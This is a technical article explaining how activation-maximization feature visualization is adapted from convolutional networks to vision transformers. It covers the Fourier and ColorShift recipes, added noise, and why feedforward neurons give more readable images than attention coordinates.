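# Feature visualization of vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

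## What is feature visualization, and how do the two kinds of network differ inside?

Feature visualization produces a picture of what a chosen unit inside an image-processing neural network responds to. The unit may be a single neuron, a channel of neurons that apply the same filter, one of the network's output scores, or a direction extracted from the network's activity. Researchers developed the method on convolutional networks, for years the standard architecture for image recognition, where it produced pictures of curves, fur, wheels and dogs' heads. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) then showed that a quite different design, the vision transformer (ViT), could match or beat convolutional networks given enough training data. Feature visualization gives poor images when applied unchanged to a ViT. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn* (Ghiasi, Kazemi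 and colleagues, 2022) presented a version that works and used it to compare what the two kinds of network learn.

### The search for an image

The usual procedure is activation maximization, a name that comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Write x for an image and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives x. The weights of the trained network stay fixed, and the task is to find

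x* = arg max a(x),

the image for which a(x) is largest. For a deep network nobody can solve this exactly, because a(x) is a non-convex function that may have many separate peaks. What one can do is climb. The search starts from an image of random noise, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixel values, and moves the image a short way in that direction:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x,

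where η is the step size. It then repeats the step, often a thousand times or more. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and backpropagation delivers the derivatives for all of them in one pass. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out, this is much the same process as ordinary training, except that the image changes and the weights do not.

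Erhan and colleagues added one condition, that the image keep a fixed norm ‖x‖ = ρ, which measures the overall size of the pixel values. Without this condition, the activation of a first-layer unit would have no maximum. The activation (before any nonlinearity, and leaving out a constant) is a weighted sum w·x, so doubling an image with a positive activation would double the activation. With the condition, the best image is x* = ρw/‖w‖, the unit's own filter, rescaled. Deeper layers have no such formula, and the search may end at a local maximum.

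For large networks, fixing the image's norm is far too weak a constraint. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that plain gradient ascent fills the image with high-frequency patterns that excite the unit strongly but resemble nothing in particular. Practical methods therefore add an image prior, a constraint that pushes the result to look more like a natural image.

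An obvious alternative to optimization is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most, its natural exemplars. Erhan and colleagues considered this first, but objected that someone must then decide how many photographs to keep and work out what they have in common, and that inspection does not easily reveal which part of a photograph activated the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert add that photographs mix what causes the unit to activate with what merely tends to accompany it, while optimization separates the two.

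Natural exemplars, however, have the advantage of variety. The ascent usually returns one extreme case, which can mislead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert examined one channel whose synthesized image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. They then produced several images at once, adding a term to the objective that pushed the images apart. Some of these had no eyes and one curved the other way, so fur texture seemed the better reading. The photographs supported this reading, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the channel. It therefore seems sensible to show both kinds of picture, as Ghiasi and colleagues did when they paired their synthesized images with the ImageNet photographs that activate the same unit most. ImageNet is the standard collection in this field, with about 1.3 million photographs in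 1,000 classes.

### Early work on convolutional networks

Erhan and colleagues used two older designs, deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, rather than convolutional networks. Their images were small, either handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes. They started the ascent from nine random images per unit, found to their surprise that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, and checked that each pattern mainly activated its own unit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, were by their own account the first to apply the method to convolutional networks for ImageNet. They maximized a class score minus a penalty λ‖x‖², which serves the same purpose as the fixed norm. They used the raw score rather than the class probability because the probability can also be raised by lowering the scores of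 other classes. In the same year Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied the intermediate layers with a different method, projecting the activity of a feature map back to the input patterns that excited it. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published an image for every channel of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the blog post that announced their article, describes how the images change with depth: edges first, then textures, patterns, parts and finally objects. These labels are people's descriptions of the images, not measurements, but the sequence became the standard against which later authors compared transformers.

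### One photograph in a convolutional network

A convolutional network might take as input a colour photograph 224 pixels on each side. Its first layer has a set of small filters, which are grids of weights covering, for example, 3 × 3 pixels in all three colours. The layer multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values at one position and adds up the products, then repeats this at every other position with the same weights. The results form a grid of numbers called a feature map, or channel. If the filter's weights match a vertical edge, the channel has high values wherever the photograph has a vertical edge. The network then applies a nonlinearity, commonly ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer applies its own filters to all the channels from the previous layer, so one of its channels can combine several kinds of edge into a corner or a curve.

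Since the filters are small, a value in the first layer depends on only 3 × 3 pixels. A value in the second layer depends on 3 × 3 values of the first, and so on 5 × 5 pixels, and a value in the third depends on 7 × 7. The region of pixels that a value depends on is its receptive field. Layers that shrink the grid, by pooling neighbouring values or skipping positions, make the receptive field grow much faster, and deep in the network it can cover most of the photograph. This design also gives the network two properties that it doesn't have to learn. The first is locality, which means that a layer combines neighbouring values before the network can relate distant ones. The second is translation equivariance, which means that if a pattern moves across the photograph, the response moves with it across the channel.

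A single neuron here is one channel at one position. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly maximized whole channels, an objective that rewards the pattern a channel responds to wherever it appears in the image.

### The same photograph in ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the vision transformer with patches 16 pixels square, and Ghiasi and colleagues used it for most of their demonstrations. It cuts a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches (224/16 = 14), or 196 in total. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch's token. (The two counts match by coincidence; the "Large" model has 1,024 numbers per token for the same patches.) The network adds a learned position vector to each token, which is the token's only record of where its patch came from. It also puts an extra token, called CLS,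 at the front, for a total of 197 tokens of 768 numbers each. The classifier at the end of the network uses only the CLS token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on 224-pixel images but usually fine-tuned at 384 pixels, where patches of the same size form a grid of 24 × 24 = 576.

The tokens now pass through 12 blocks of the same design. If z stands for the tokens that enter a block, the block computes

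z′ = z + Attention(LN(z)),

z″ = z′ + Feedforward(LN(z′)),

where LN is layer normalization, a rescaling of each token.

Attention moves information between tokens. It computes three vectors from each token, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two fit. After a scaling and a softmax, which makes the weights for each receiving token add up to one, the receiving token gets the sum of all the values in those proportions:

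softmax(qkᵀ/√64) v.

The 64 is the length of these vectors, because ViT-B/16 runs 12 such operations, called heads, side by side and divides the 768 numbers equally among them. A final linear map mixes the heads' results. Distance has no built-in role in these operations, so a patch in one corner can use information from the opposite corner in the first block, which no value in an early convolutional layer can do.

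The feedforward part processes each token separately, using the same weights for all of them. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity called GELU, and compresses the result back to 768. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The 3,072 numbers just after GELU are the feedforward neurons. The model has 12 blocks, so it has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of these neurons, each with a value at every token.

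In both equations the block adds its result to what was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. They were writing about language models, but the term also applies to a ViT because it has the same additive structure. The stream stays 768 numbers wide from the first block to the last.

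Networks can differ because of their training as well as their architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularization, were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets (a widely used family of convolutional networks) of comparable size, but that ViTs did better with datasets of 14 million to 300 million images. A difference between a particular ViT and a particular ResNet may therefore come from the data, unless both learned from the same images. It may also come from the training task. CLIP, for example, learns from captions instead of class labels. Its image encoder, which may be a ResNet or a ViT, learns to match each image with the right caption from a list.

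### What takes the place of a channel

A transformer has no feature maps as such. It has, at any given point in a block, one vector for each patch. Ghiasi and colleagues take the i-th entry of that vector at every patch of layer l and stack these entries into a new vector, f(l,i). For a 224-pixel input this has 196 entries, which one can lay out again as a 14 × 14 grid. The quantity to maximize is their sum over the patches p,

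a(x) = Σₚ f(l,i)ₚ,

before any image prior comes in. For the feedforward neurons the likeness to a channel is more than a matter of layout. The feedforward weights are the same for every token, so entry i is the outcome of the same calculation at every patch, just as a channel is the outcome of the same filter at every position. The grid also serves as an activation map, which shows over what parts of a photograph the unit fires.

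Zhu and Cangelosi draw the same correspondence. They aggregate one hidden dimension of a transformer layer over all tokens, but they read it from the layer's hidden states, while Ghiasi and colleagues generally read the feedforward neurons after GELU. The choice of coordinate greatly affects whether the image is readable.

The analogy is limited because a value in a convolutional channel depends only on the pixels in its receptive field, while a token also contains information from other patches, gathered through attention. When a unit has a high value at one patch, whatever excited it may therefore not be in that patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance over which attention gathers information and found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others in the same layers attend mainly to nearby patches.

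In either architecture, a single unit may represent more than one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs "polysemantic". Its example is a neuron in GoogLeNet that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images synthesized for this neuron showed recognizable eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle feature that cats and cars share. A single run of activation maximization on a polysemantic unit can settle on one of the meanings or blend them, and a viewer can't tell from the resulting image which has happened. Some researchers therefore visualize directions found by a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

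## How is activation maximization adapted to a vision transformer?

Plain gradient ascent produces fine, meaningless patterns. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described a remedy in *Feature Visualization* that became standard for convolutional networks. It works poorly on a ViT, and Ghiasi and colleagues replaced most of it.

### The standard recipe

Nobody fully understands where the fine patterns come from. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suspect the layers that pool neighbouring values or skip positions, because backpropagation through such a layer puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient, and the ascent copies it into the image. Zhu and Cangelosi give the more general reason that networks can use fine detail people do not notice, so a search for high activation will find such detail too. This second reason probably matters more for ViT-B/16, because its only step that pools values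 or skips positions is the one that cuts the image into patches.

One can penalize fine patterns directly, or blur the image a little after every step. Both methods also suppress sharp edges, which the unit may really respond to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred to change the coordinates in which the search moves. Any image is a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform F gives the strength and position of each. Slow waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves make up the fine detail. Let z hold one coefficient per wave and let w hold a fixed positive weight for each, larger for the slow waves. The image is then

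x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the search adjusts z instead of the pixels.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a coefficient contains the wave's weight w, and turning the coefficients back into an image multiplies by w again. One step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes that wave in the image w² times as much as a step on the pixels would. If one wave has ten times the weight of another, it moves a hundred times as far for the same pixel gradient. The recipe uses Adam, an optimizer that evens out the step sizes of different coordinates, so the ratio is closer to ten. If all the weights were equal, plain gradient ascent would follow the same path as ascent on the pixels, because the Fourier transform only rotates the space of images.

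The weights in *Feature Visualization* come from natural images and make the coefficients of a typical photograph equally large, on average, at every frequency. Red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert similarly measured these correlations in the training set and chose uncorrelated colour coordinates.

This change of coordinates, known as preconditioning, does not move the peaks of the activation, but it changes the path of the search and perhaps which peak it reaches. A high-frequency wave can still grow if the gradient keeps strengthening it over many steps. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether the method only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a constraint, though they saw fewer fine patterns when they used it alone.

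The other half of the recipe is a set of random transformations. With τ for a transformation drawn afresh at each step and E for the average over such draws, the search is for

z* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)))].

In the published settings, the ascent runs for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. The transformations pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding away. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image rotates by three degrees, but a texture such as fur remains recognizable.

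### What goes wrong on a transformer

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured this failure in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They applied the Fourier recipe to the class scores of a ViT and made ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then averaged the magnitude of each frequency, |F(x)|, over all the images, and did the same for the ImageNet training photographs. The synthesized images had far more of their energy in the high frequencies than the photographs. Fel and colleagues did not observe this with LeNet or VGG, two older convolutional networks. They tentatively suggest that the extra weight on low frequencies is no longer enough when a network is very deep, so high frequencies eventually appear in the image.

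The measurement covers class scores, not hidden units, and LeNet and VGG differ from a ViT in depth as well as design, so it can't show whether attention causes the failure. Other results in the same paper suggest that it doesn't. Fel and colleagues also list ResNet50V2, a modern convolutional network, among the models on which the old recipe fails. They tested whether six other classifiers recognized the intended class in 500 Fourier images from each network. On average, the classifiers did so for about 40% of the images from the ViT and 38% of those from ResNet50V2, so by this test the recipe did no worse on the transformer.

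Hidden units have the same problem. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) synthesized images for nine networks to compare how well people can understand their single units. They found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet did not work well even on other convolutional networks. When they applied the existing method to the feedforward layers of a ViT, it produced visually incoherent images.

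On a ViT, the search can reach a high activation and still produce an unreadable image. Fel and colleagues ran the Fourier recipe with and without its random transformations on FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts patches of different sizes. Removing the transformations raised the class score from 3.22 to 12.4 but moved the images further from real photographs. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by their features in another network and is lower for similar sets, rose from 259 to 312.5. The transformations therefore clearly help on a ViT, though not enough. Since the unreadable images achieve higher activations, any method that gives readable ones has to rule them out.

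Some results look worse than others. In 2025 Zhu and Cangelosi used a Fourier recipe with random shifts, scalings and rotations on ViT-B/16, for 1,000 steps per image. The image for the ladybug class had red and black spots, as it did for three convolutional networks, but the ViT's class images were more diffuse and had no clear spatial boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the global reach of attention, but the recipe could equally be the cause. Their printed algorithm has no weights w, so the move to Fourier coordinates has no effect on a plain gradient step. Unless their code contains something more, most of the recipe's effect must come from the random transformations.

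### Random colours instead of tuned penalties

Two of the steps that Ghiasi and colleagues later used for transformer units come from *Plug-In Inversion* (2022), an earlier paper by an overlapping group. In that paper, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues wanted a single method that would produce an image for any class from any classifier. Existing methods added penalties to the objective, and the right weight for each penalty varied greatly between networks. One successful method, DeepInversion, also matched statistics stored during training by batch normalization layers, which ViTs don't have.

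Their main addition is ColorShift, which changes the contrast and brightness of each colour channel at random:

ColorShift(x) = σx − μ.

Here μ consists of three numbers, one per colour channel, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The three entries of σ are exponentials of numbers drawn from the same range, so they lie between about 0.37 and 2.72. ColorShift was tested on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, a kind of network that is easier to visualize than most. Without ColorShift, a small penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels left the image noisy and a large one blurred it. With ColorShift, the penalty's weight hardly mattered, and the method worked even without the penalty.

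*Plug-In Inversion* conjectures that ColorShift helps because an image whose colours keep changing can't score highly by having natural colours and must contain the right shapes. Random flips, crops, greyscale conversion and a milder colour change all performed worse in the same test. ColorShift also makes the colours of the images a poor guide to what the network responds to. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the odd colours of their images to ColorShift.

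The other step, augmentation ensembling, applies different ColorShifts to several copies of the current image and averages their losses. The experiments used up to 32 copies, as many as the graphics card could hold, but one or two already gave satisfactory images and more improved them slightly. The complete method also shifts the image at random and grows it from a small patch in the centre to full size, in seven stages of 400 iterations each. Each stage enlarges the patch and adds a border of noise, which keeps the main object near the middle.

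To evaluate the method, they made one image per ImageNet class from ViT-B/32, the Base model with larger patches, and showed these images to a range of other pretrained networks. On average, the networks recognized the intended class in 77.0% of cases, compared with 35.2% for images made with DeepDream, the baseline that relies on penalties. The method had no advantage for ResMLP-36, which uses neither convolution nor attention, where it reached 49.2% and DeepDream reached 51.3%. The baseline needs tuning for each network, so poor tuning may explain some of its lower score on the ViT. The test also doesn't measure whether people can recognize the images, but it does show that the ViT images contain something that networks with different weights recognize.

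### The recipe for transformer units

Ghiasi and colleagues reused random shifts, ColorShift and ensembling, but left out the growth in stages. They don't describe using Fourier coordinates, so the search works directly on the pixels. They added Gaussian noise and kept a small penalty on total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. They maximized the patch sum defined earlier, Σₚ f(l,i)ₚ, usually for a feedforward neuron. The procedure for a 224-pixel ViT, with the sign of the penalty corrected, is as follows.

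```
x ← random noise, 224 × 224 pixels × 3 colours
for t = 0, 1, ..., 399:
    s ← 0.5 · (1 − t/400)                  noise level, from 0.5 towards 0
    η ← 0.05 · (1 + cos(π · t/400))        learning rate, from 0.1 towards 0
    for k = 1, ..., 8:
        y ← x, shifted by −32 to 32 pixels in each direction
        draw μ: one number from (−1, 1) per colour
        draw σ: exp of one number from (−1, 1) per colour
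        y ← σ · y + μ
        y ← y + s · (fresh standard normal noise for every pixel)
        J[k] ← sum over patches of f(l,i) for input y  −  0.00005 · TV(y)
    g ← gradient of J[1] + ... + J[8] with respect to x
    x ← x + one Adam step with gradient g and learning rate η
return x
```

Adam runs with the parameters 0.5 and 0.99, so its running average of the gradient covers only about two steps. Each image takes 400 steps with eight copies per step, or 3,200 forward and backward passes. Ghiasi and colleagues report that this takes at most 90 seconds on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti. On the same type of card, Zimmermann and colleagues needed two to 90 minutes per batch of images from convolutional networks, mostly because they also optimized the images in a batch to differ from one another.

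In a transformer, the shift of up to 32 pixels helps keep the search from building a pattern that excites the unit only when the pattern lines up exactly with the patch borders. ViT-B/16 always cuts the image at the same places, every 16 pixels, but the shift makes these borders fall on a different part of the image at almost every step, so a pattern must work in all of these positions.

ColorShift prevents solutions that depend on an exact colour or contrast, for the reasons conjectured in the earlier paper. Each of the eight copies in the batch gives a gradient that depends partly on the image and partly on that copy's random shift, colours and noise. Averaging over eight independent copies reduces the random part by a factor of √8, about 2.8, and leaves the common part unchanged.

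The effect of the noise is less obvious. If a unit's activation were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the noise would average out and change nothing. It matters because the activation of a deep network has narrow peaks, where a very specific combination of pixel values gives a high response. Suppose that along one direction in the space of images the activation has a peak of height 1 and the bell shape exp(−u²/2b²), with width b. The average over noise of standard deviation s then has height

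b/√(b² + s²).

With s = 0.5, a peak of width 0.1 shrinks to a height of 0.20, while one of width 1 keeps a height of 0.89. At first, the search can find only the broad peaks, which belong to patterns that still excite the unit when every pixel is somewhat wrong. The narrow peaks return as the noise declines, but by then the image has settled on a broad one.

The falling learning rate also helps keep fine patterns from returning during the last 40 steps, when the noise is at or below 0.05 and too weak to hide much. Adam moves a pixel by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the learning rates of those 40 steps add up to only about 0.03, which leaves little room for a new pattern to form.

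The penalty on total variation is meant to prevent rough images, yet it may contribute very little. Ghiasi and colleagues do not print a formula for it. In *Plug-In Inversion* it is the size of the difference between the image and a copy of itself moved by one pixel, summed over a horizontal, a vertical and a diagonal move:

TV(x) = ‖x − x_right‖ + ‖x − x_down‖ + ‖x − x_diagonal‖.

If neighbouring values in a 224-pixel image typically differ by 0.1, each term of the penalty is about 39 and the total is 116. Multiplied by 0.00005, this becomes 0.006, while a neuron with an activation of 1 at every patch adds 196 to the objective. Unless the code scales the penalty differently, nearly all the regularization must come from the random disturbances, which would agree with the earlier paper's finding about ColorShift.

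Ghiasi and colleagues ran the ViT recipe on 38 models, including Swin and other ViT variants. Fel and colleagues claim that the Fourier recipe fails on modern architectures no matter how many transformations are applied. Both claims can be true if the kind of transformation matters more than the number. The standard set consists mainly of shifts, scalings and rotations, whereas the ViT recipe disturbs the colour and value of every pixel. Fel and colleagues did not include the ViT recipe in their benchmark, so their figures don't show which approach gives better images.

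### Where the text and the formulas differ

Anyone who implements the method from the equations of Ghiasi and colleagues will run into two difficulties. Their second equation reads

x* = arg max Σₖ L(aₖ(x), l, i) + λTV(aₖ(x)),

where aₖ(x) is the k-th disturbed copy and L is the sum over patches. Since the whole expression is to be as large as possible, the plus sign rewards rough images. The accompanying text states that they "penalize total variation", so the sign should be a minus. The slip has a likely origin. Optimization code usually minimizes a loss, and in the loss −L + λTV the plus is correct. With λ at 0.00005 the error may do no visible harm, but a reader who raises λ to get a smoother image would get a noisier one.

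The name "Gaussian smoothing" is also confusing. In image processing it means blurring, where each pixel takes a weighted average of its neighbours. The paper's formula is GS(x) = x + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution, which makes each copy rougher. The name fits only the activation as a function of the image. Averaging a(x + ε) over the noise replaces the activation at x with a weighted average over nearby images, which smooths the function, as shown above for a single peak, without blurring the image. Ghiasi and colleagues cite earlier work on saliency maps and adversarial robustness that adds noise for this purpose. The formula also gives the noise a standard deviation of 1, while the appendix gives a schedule from 0.5 to 0. The schedule is more specific and presumably describes what they ran.

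### Is the added noise a legitimate step?

Zimmermann and colleagues selected feedforward neurons, as Ghiasi and colleagues did, but chose not to use that group's procedure for synthesizing images. They wrote in their main text that one step "seems hard to justify", and identified it in Appendix A.4 as the added noise. They argue that this step amounts to a random search through the space of images for ones that activate the unit, and add that the images become unintelligible again if the noise is removed or weakened. They therefore showed participants only photographs for ViTs, so their results don't measure how well synthesized images from ViTs inform people.

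Ghiasi and colleagues add noise only to temporary copies y of the stored image x. Their published procedure computes a gradient at each noisy copy and moves x along the sum. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, each step estimates the direction in which the smoothed activation rises fastest. With eight copies the estimate is rough, so the image will wander somewhat, as it does in any method that relies on random transformations, including the one Zimmermann and colleagues used for convolutional networks. The procedure still differs from a random search, which proposes random changes to an image and keeps those that raise the activation.

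A synthesized image needs to activate the unit strongly, and one can measure the activation without knowing how the image was made. A random search would therefore not be a fault in itself.

The other part of the objection has more weight. If legibility depends on strong noise, then the noise helps to determine what the pictures can show. When a unit responds to both a coarse pattern and a faint, fine one, the recipe will favour the coarse one, so the absence of fine texture from a picture is weak evidence that the unit ignores it. The same holds, to a lesser degree, for every image prior, and images from convolutional networks also fill with noise when they are optimized without constraints. For example, the method that Fel and colleagues proposed, which fixes the magnitude of each wave at its average in photographs, also adds noise, but only uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. Its standard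 deviation is 0.06, about a ninth of the starting level in the ViT recipe if both use the same pixel scale.

Fel and colleagues measured the effect of their weaker noise on FlexiViT. With random cropping already switched off, removing the noise raised the class score from 8.18 to 11.7 and the Fréchet distance to photographs from 299.2 to 324.5. So even a little noise brings the result closer to natural images but lowers the activation. There are no comparable figures for the ViT recipe, only a remark by Zimmermann and colleagues that weaker noise spoils the images. Later methods have mostly relied on other constraints. *VITAL* (2025), for example, aligns the image with the distribution of real features, and its tests include two Large ViTs.

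For convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues accepted a synthesized image only if it activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. The same check would suit the ViT recipe. Ghiasi and colleagues don't describe one, though they show photographs beside their images for visual comparison. If the finished ViT images passed this check without noise added to the input, they would at least be genuine examples of what excites the unit. A comparison with convolutional networks would also require the same amount of noise for both architectures, because otherwise a difference between the images might come from the recipe.

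## Which part of a transformer block gives readable images?

In a ViT, feature visualization can target the queries, keys and values, the attention output, the residual stream, the feedforward neurons or the output scores. Ghiasi and colleagues obtained readable images from the feedforward neurons and poor ones from the attention layer. They attributed the difference to the number of coordinates, which is 3,072 in the feedforward layer and 768 in the attention layer. A more likely explanation is that GELU acts on each feedforward neuron separately, while nothing in the network's computation singles out one coordinate of a query or of the residual stream.

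### What each target showed

Ghiasi and colleagues began with the attention layer. They generated images that maximized single coordinates of the queries, keys and values in early and deep layers. The images were full of high-frequency patterns and looked no different for early layers than for deep ones.

The inputs to the attention layers gave somewhat more readable images. In an appendix of failed examples, Ghiasi and colleagues pair each synthesized image with the ImageNet validation photograph that activates the same coordinate most. The synthesized images are roughly meaningful in early layers but not in deeper ones. An attention layer takes in the normalized tokens, so these targets are essentially coordinates of the residual stream.

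The paper gives no separate result for the attention output (the vector that the attention layer adds to the residual stream), only the general statement that feedforward features were easier to interpret than those of other layers.

The feedforward neurons gave readable images. The image for one neuron in layer 5 looks like gravel. The validation photograph that activates that neuron most shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and the activation map covers the pebbles but not the lizard. A neuron in the last layer responds to shopping carts.

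Ghiasi and colleagues did not revisit the output scores, which they had covered in their earlier work on *Plug-In Inversion*. In that work, other networks usually recognized the class in images made from a ViT. Zhu and Cangelosi also visualized class scores, using ViT-B/16. Their images showed the ladybug's spots, orange and black wing textures for the monarch butterfly, and yellow-green clusters for the pineapple.

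Ghiasi and colleagues made all of these judgements about hidden units by eye. They published no readability score and no count of how many units of each kind they had inspected, so readers can't tell how large the difference is or how many feedforward neurons fail to give readable images. Their galleries of images from 38 models make it more likely that feedforward neurons are good targets in general, but the comparison with queries, keys and values covers only the plain ViT.

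### Why one coordinate looks alike in successive layers

Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that images of the same coordinate in different layers can resemble each other. They attribute this to skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each layer by adding the layer's input to its output. Because a coordinate's old value is part of its new one, an image that makes the old value large tends to make the new value large too, unless the block's own contributions cancel it. Elhage and colleagues describe this persistence in language models, where information stays in the stream until a layer removes it. They saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this.

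A rough calculation shows how strong the effect can be. After block 6, the residual stream is a sum of 13 terms: the original embedding and two contributions from each block. After block 7, it is a sum of 15. If all the terms were independent and equally variable, a coordinate's values after the two blocks would have a correlation of √(13/15), or about 0.93. Real contributions are neither independent nor equally variable, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, because neighbouring layers share most of their terms, similar images from them are weak evidence that the layers do similar work.

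Feedforward neurons have no such link. Neuron 500 of block 5 and neuron 500 of block 6 have separate weights and share only a number. Queries, keys and values also lack this link, because each block computes them with its own matrices. The skip connections therefore don't readily explain why the images of queries look the same at all depths. It is more likely that the search ends in the same kind of meaningless fine pattern whenever it finds no clearer image for the target.

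### The width explanation

Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that a ViT represents more than 768 features in vectors of 768 numbers. Each coordinate would then have to contribute to several features, making its image jumbled. The feedforward part has four times as many coordinates, so the network could keep its features relatively separate there. They think early attention inputs are more readable because the network has fewer features to store at that depth.

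This idea has some merit, because a space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so a larger number of features would have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues similarly expected the residual stream of language models to be unusually hard to interpret because so many neurons pass information through it. By the end of block 6 in ViT-B/16, 18,432 feedforward neurons have written to the stream, or 24 for each coordinate, and the same number in later blocks have yet to read from it.

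Convolutional networks, however, can give readable images with fewer coordinates. GoogLeNet, the source of many of the best-known feature visualizations, has several middle layers with 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, the same grid as the patches of ViT-B/16 but with fewer numbers at each position. All the information about the photograph that reaches the final classifier must pass through these layers. Some of their channels are polysemantic, so crowding may well occur there too, yet many give readable images. The width explanation could still hold if a ViT stores more features than GoogLeNet, but Ghiasi and colleagues don't estimate the number, so this is hard to test.

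The feedforward neurons themselves provide another objection. Let u be the normalized token that enters the feedforward part, with its 768 numbers. Neuron i computes

hᵢ = GELU(wᵢ·u + bᵢ),

where wᵢ holds the neuron's weights and bᵢ is a constant. GELU rises steadily once its input exceeds about −0.75. On a single patch, then, an image that maximizes an active neuron also maximizes wᵢ·u, which is the extent of u along one direction in the 768-dimensional space. (For the sum over patches the match is only approximate, because GELU flattens negative values and a patch where the neuron is silent hardly counts against the total.) The picture of a feedforward neuron is therefore nearly a picture of a direction in the normalized residual stream.

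Each of the 1,000 class scores is likewise a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the final, normalized CLS token, plus a constant. These scores give recognizable images.

So the 768-dimensional space does contain readable directions, perhaps many more than 768. This agrees with the premise that the space is crowded, but crowding doesn't necessarily make images unreadable. Readability seems to depend on which direction one picks, and the coordinate axes are evidently a poor choice.

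### The privileged-basis explanation

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a reason in *Softmax Linear Units* why the axes might be a poor choice. A basis is the set of axes that define a vector's coordinates. They call a basis privileged if something about the network makes those axes special, such as a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. If only linear operations surround a vector, one can multiply it by any invertible matrix M and have the next operation multiply by M⁻¹, which changes the coordinates without changing the network's output. By this criterion, feedforward activations have a privileged basis, but attention vectors and the residual stream do not. The work concerns language models, but the algebra also applies to a ViT.

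Take queries and keys first. An attention head uses them only through their dot product q·k. Let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. Then

(Rq)·(Rk) = qᵀRᵀRk = q·k.

Suppose a head had only two numbers per vector, with q = (3, 1) and k = (2, 0). Their score is 6. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 2.83) and (1.41, 1.41), and the score is still 6. Multiplying the weights and constants that produce the queries and keys by R builds this rotation into the network, and the new network classifies every photograph the same way as the old one.

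Feature visualization would nevertheless give different pictures for the two networks, because the new network's first query coordinate equals (q₁ − q₂)/√2 in the old network's coordinates, and maximizing that is a different task from maximizing q₁. Since the two networks behave identically, pictures that differ between them can hardly show what either network is doing.

The matching argument for values involves the output projection, the linear map that turns the heads' results into the attention output. Write vⱼ for the value of token j, Aᵢⱼ for the attention that token i pays to token j, and W for the part of the output projection that belongs to one head. The head contributes

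W Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

to token i. Now replace each vⱼ with Mvⱼ and W with WM⁻¹. Since the attention weights are plain numbers, M moves out of the sum and cancels:

WM⁻¹ Σⱼ AᵢⱼMvⱼ = WM⁻¹M Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ = W Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ.

In ViT-B/16 these changes must stay within one head's 64 coordinates, because each head has its own attention weights. The head a coordinate belongs to is therefore meaningful, but its particular axis within that head is not.

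The same trick works on a larger scale in the residual stream. One can rotate the embeddings and everything the layers write to the stream, then undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it. Layer normalization complicates this slightly, because it subtracts the average of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation. A rotation that leaves the vector (1, 1, ..., 1) unchanged preserves both quantities, and the next matrix can absorb the learned scale of each coordinate. A vast number of rotations meet this condition. The attention output and the final output of the feedforward part use the coordinates of the stream, so the same argument applies to them.

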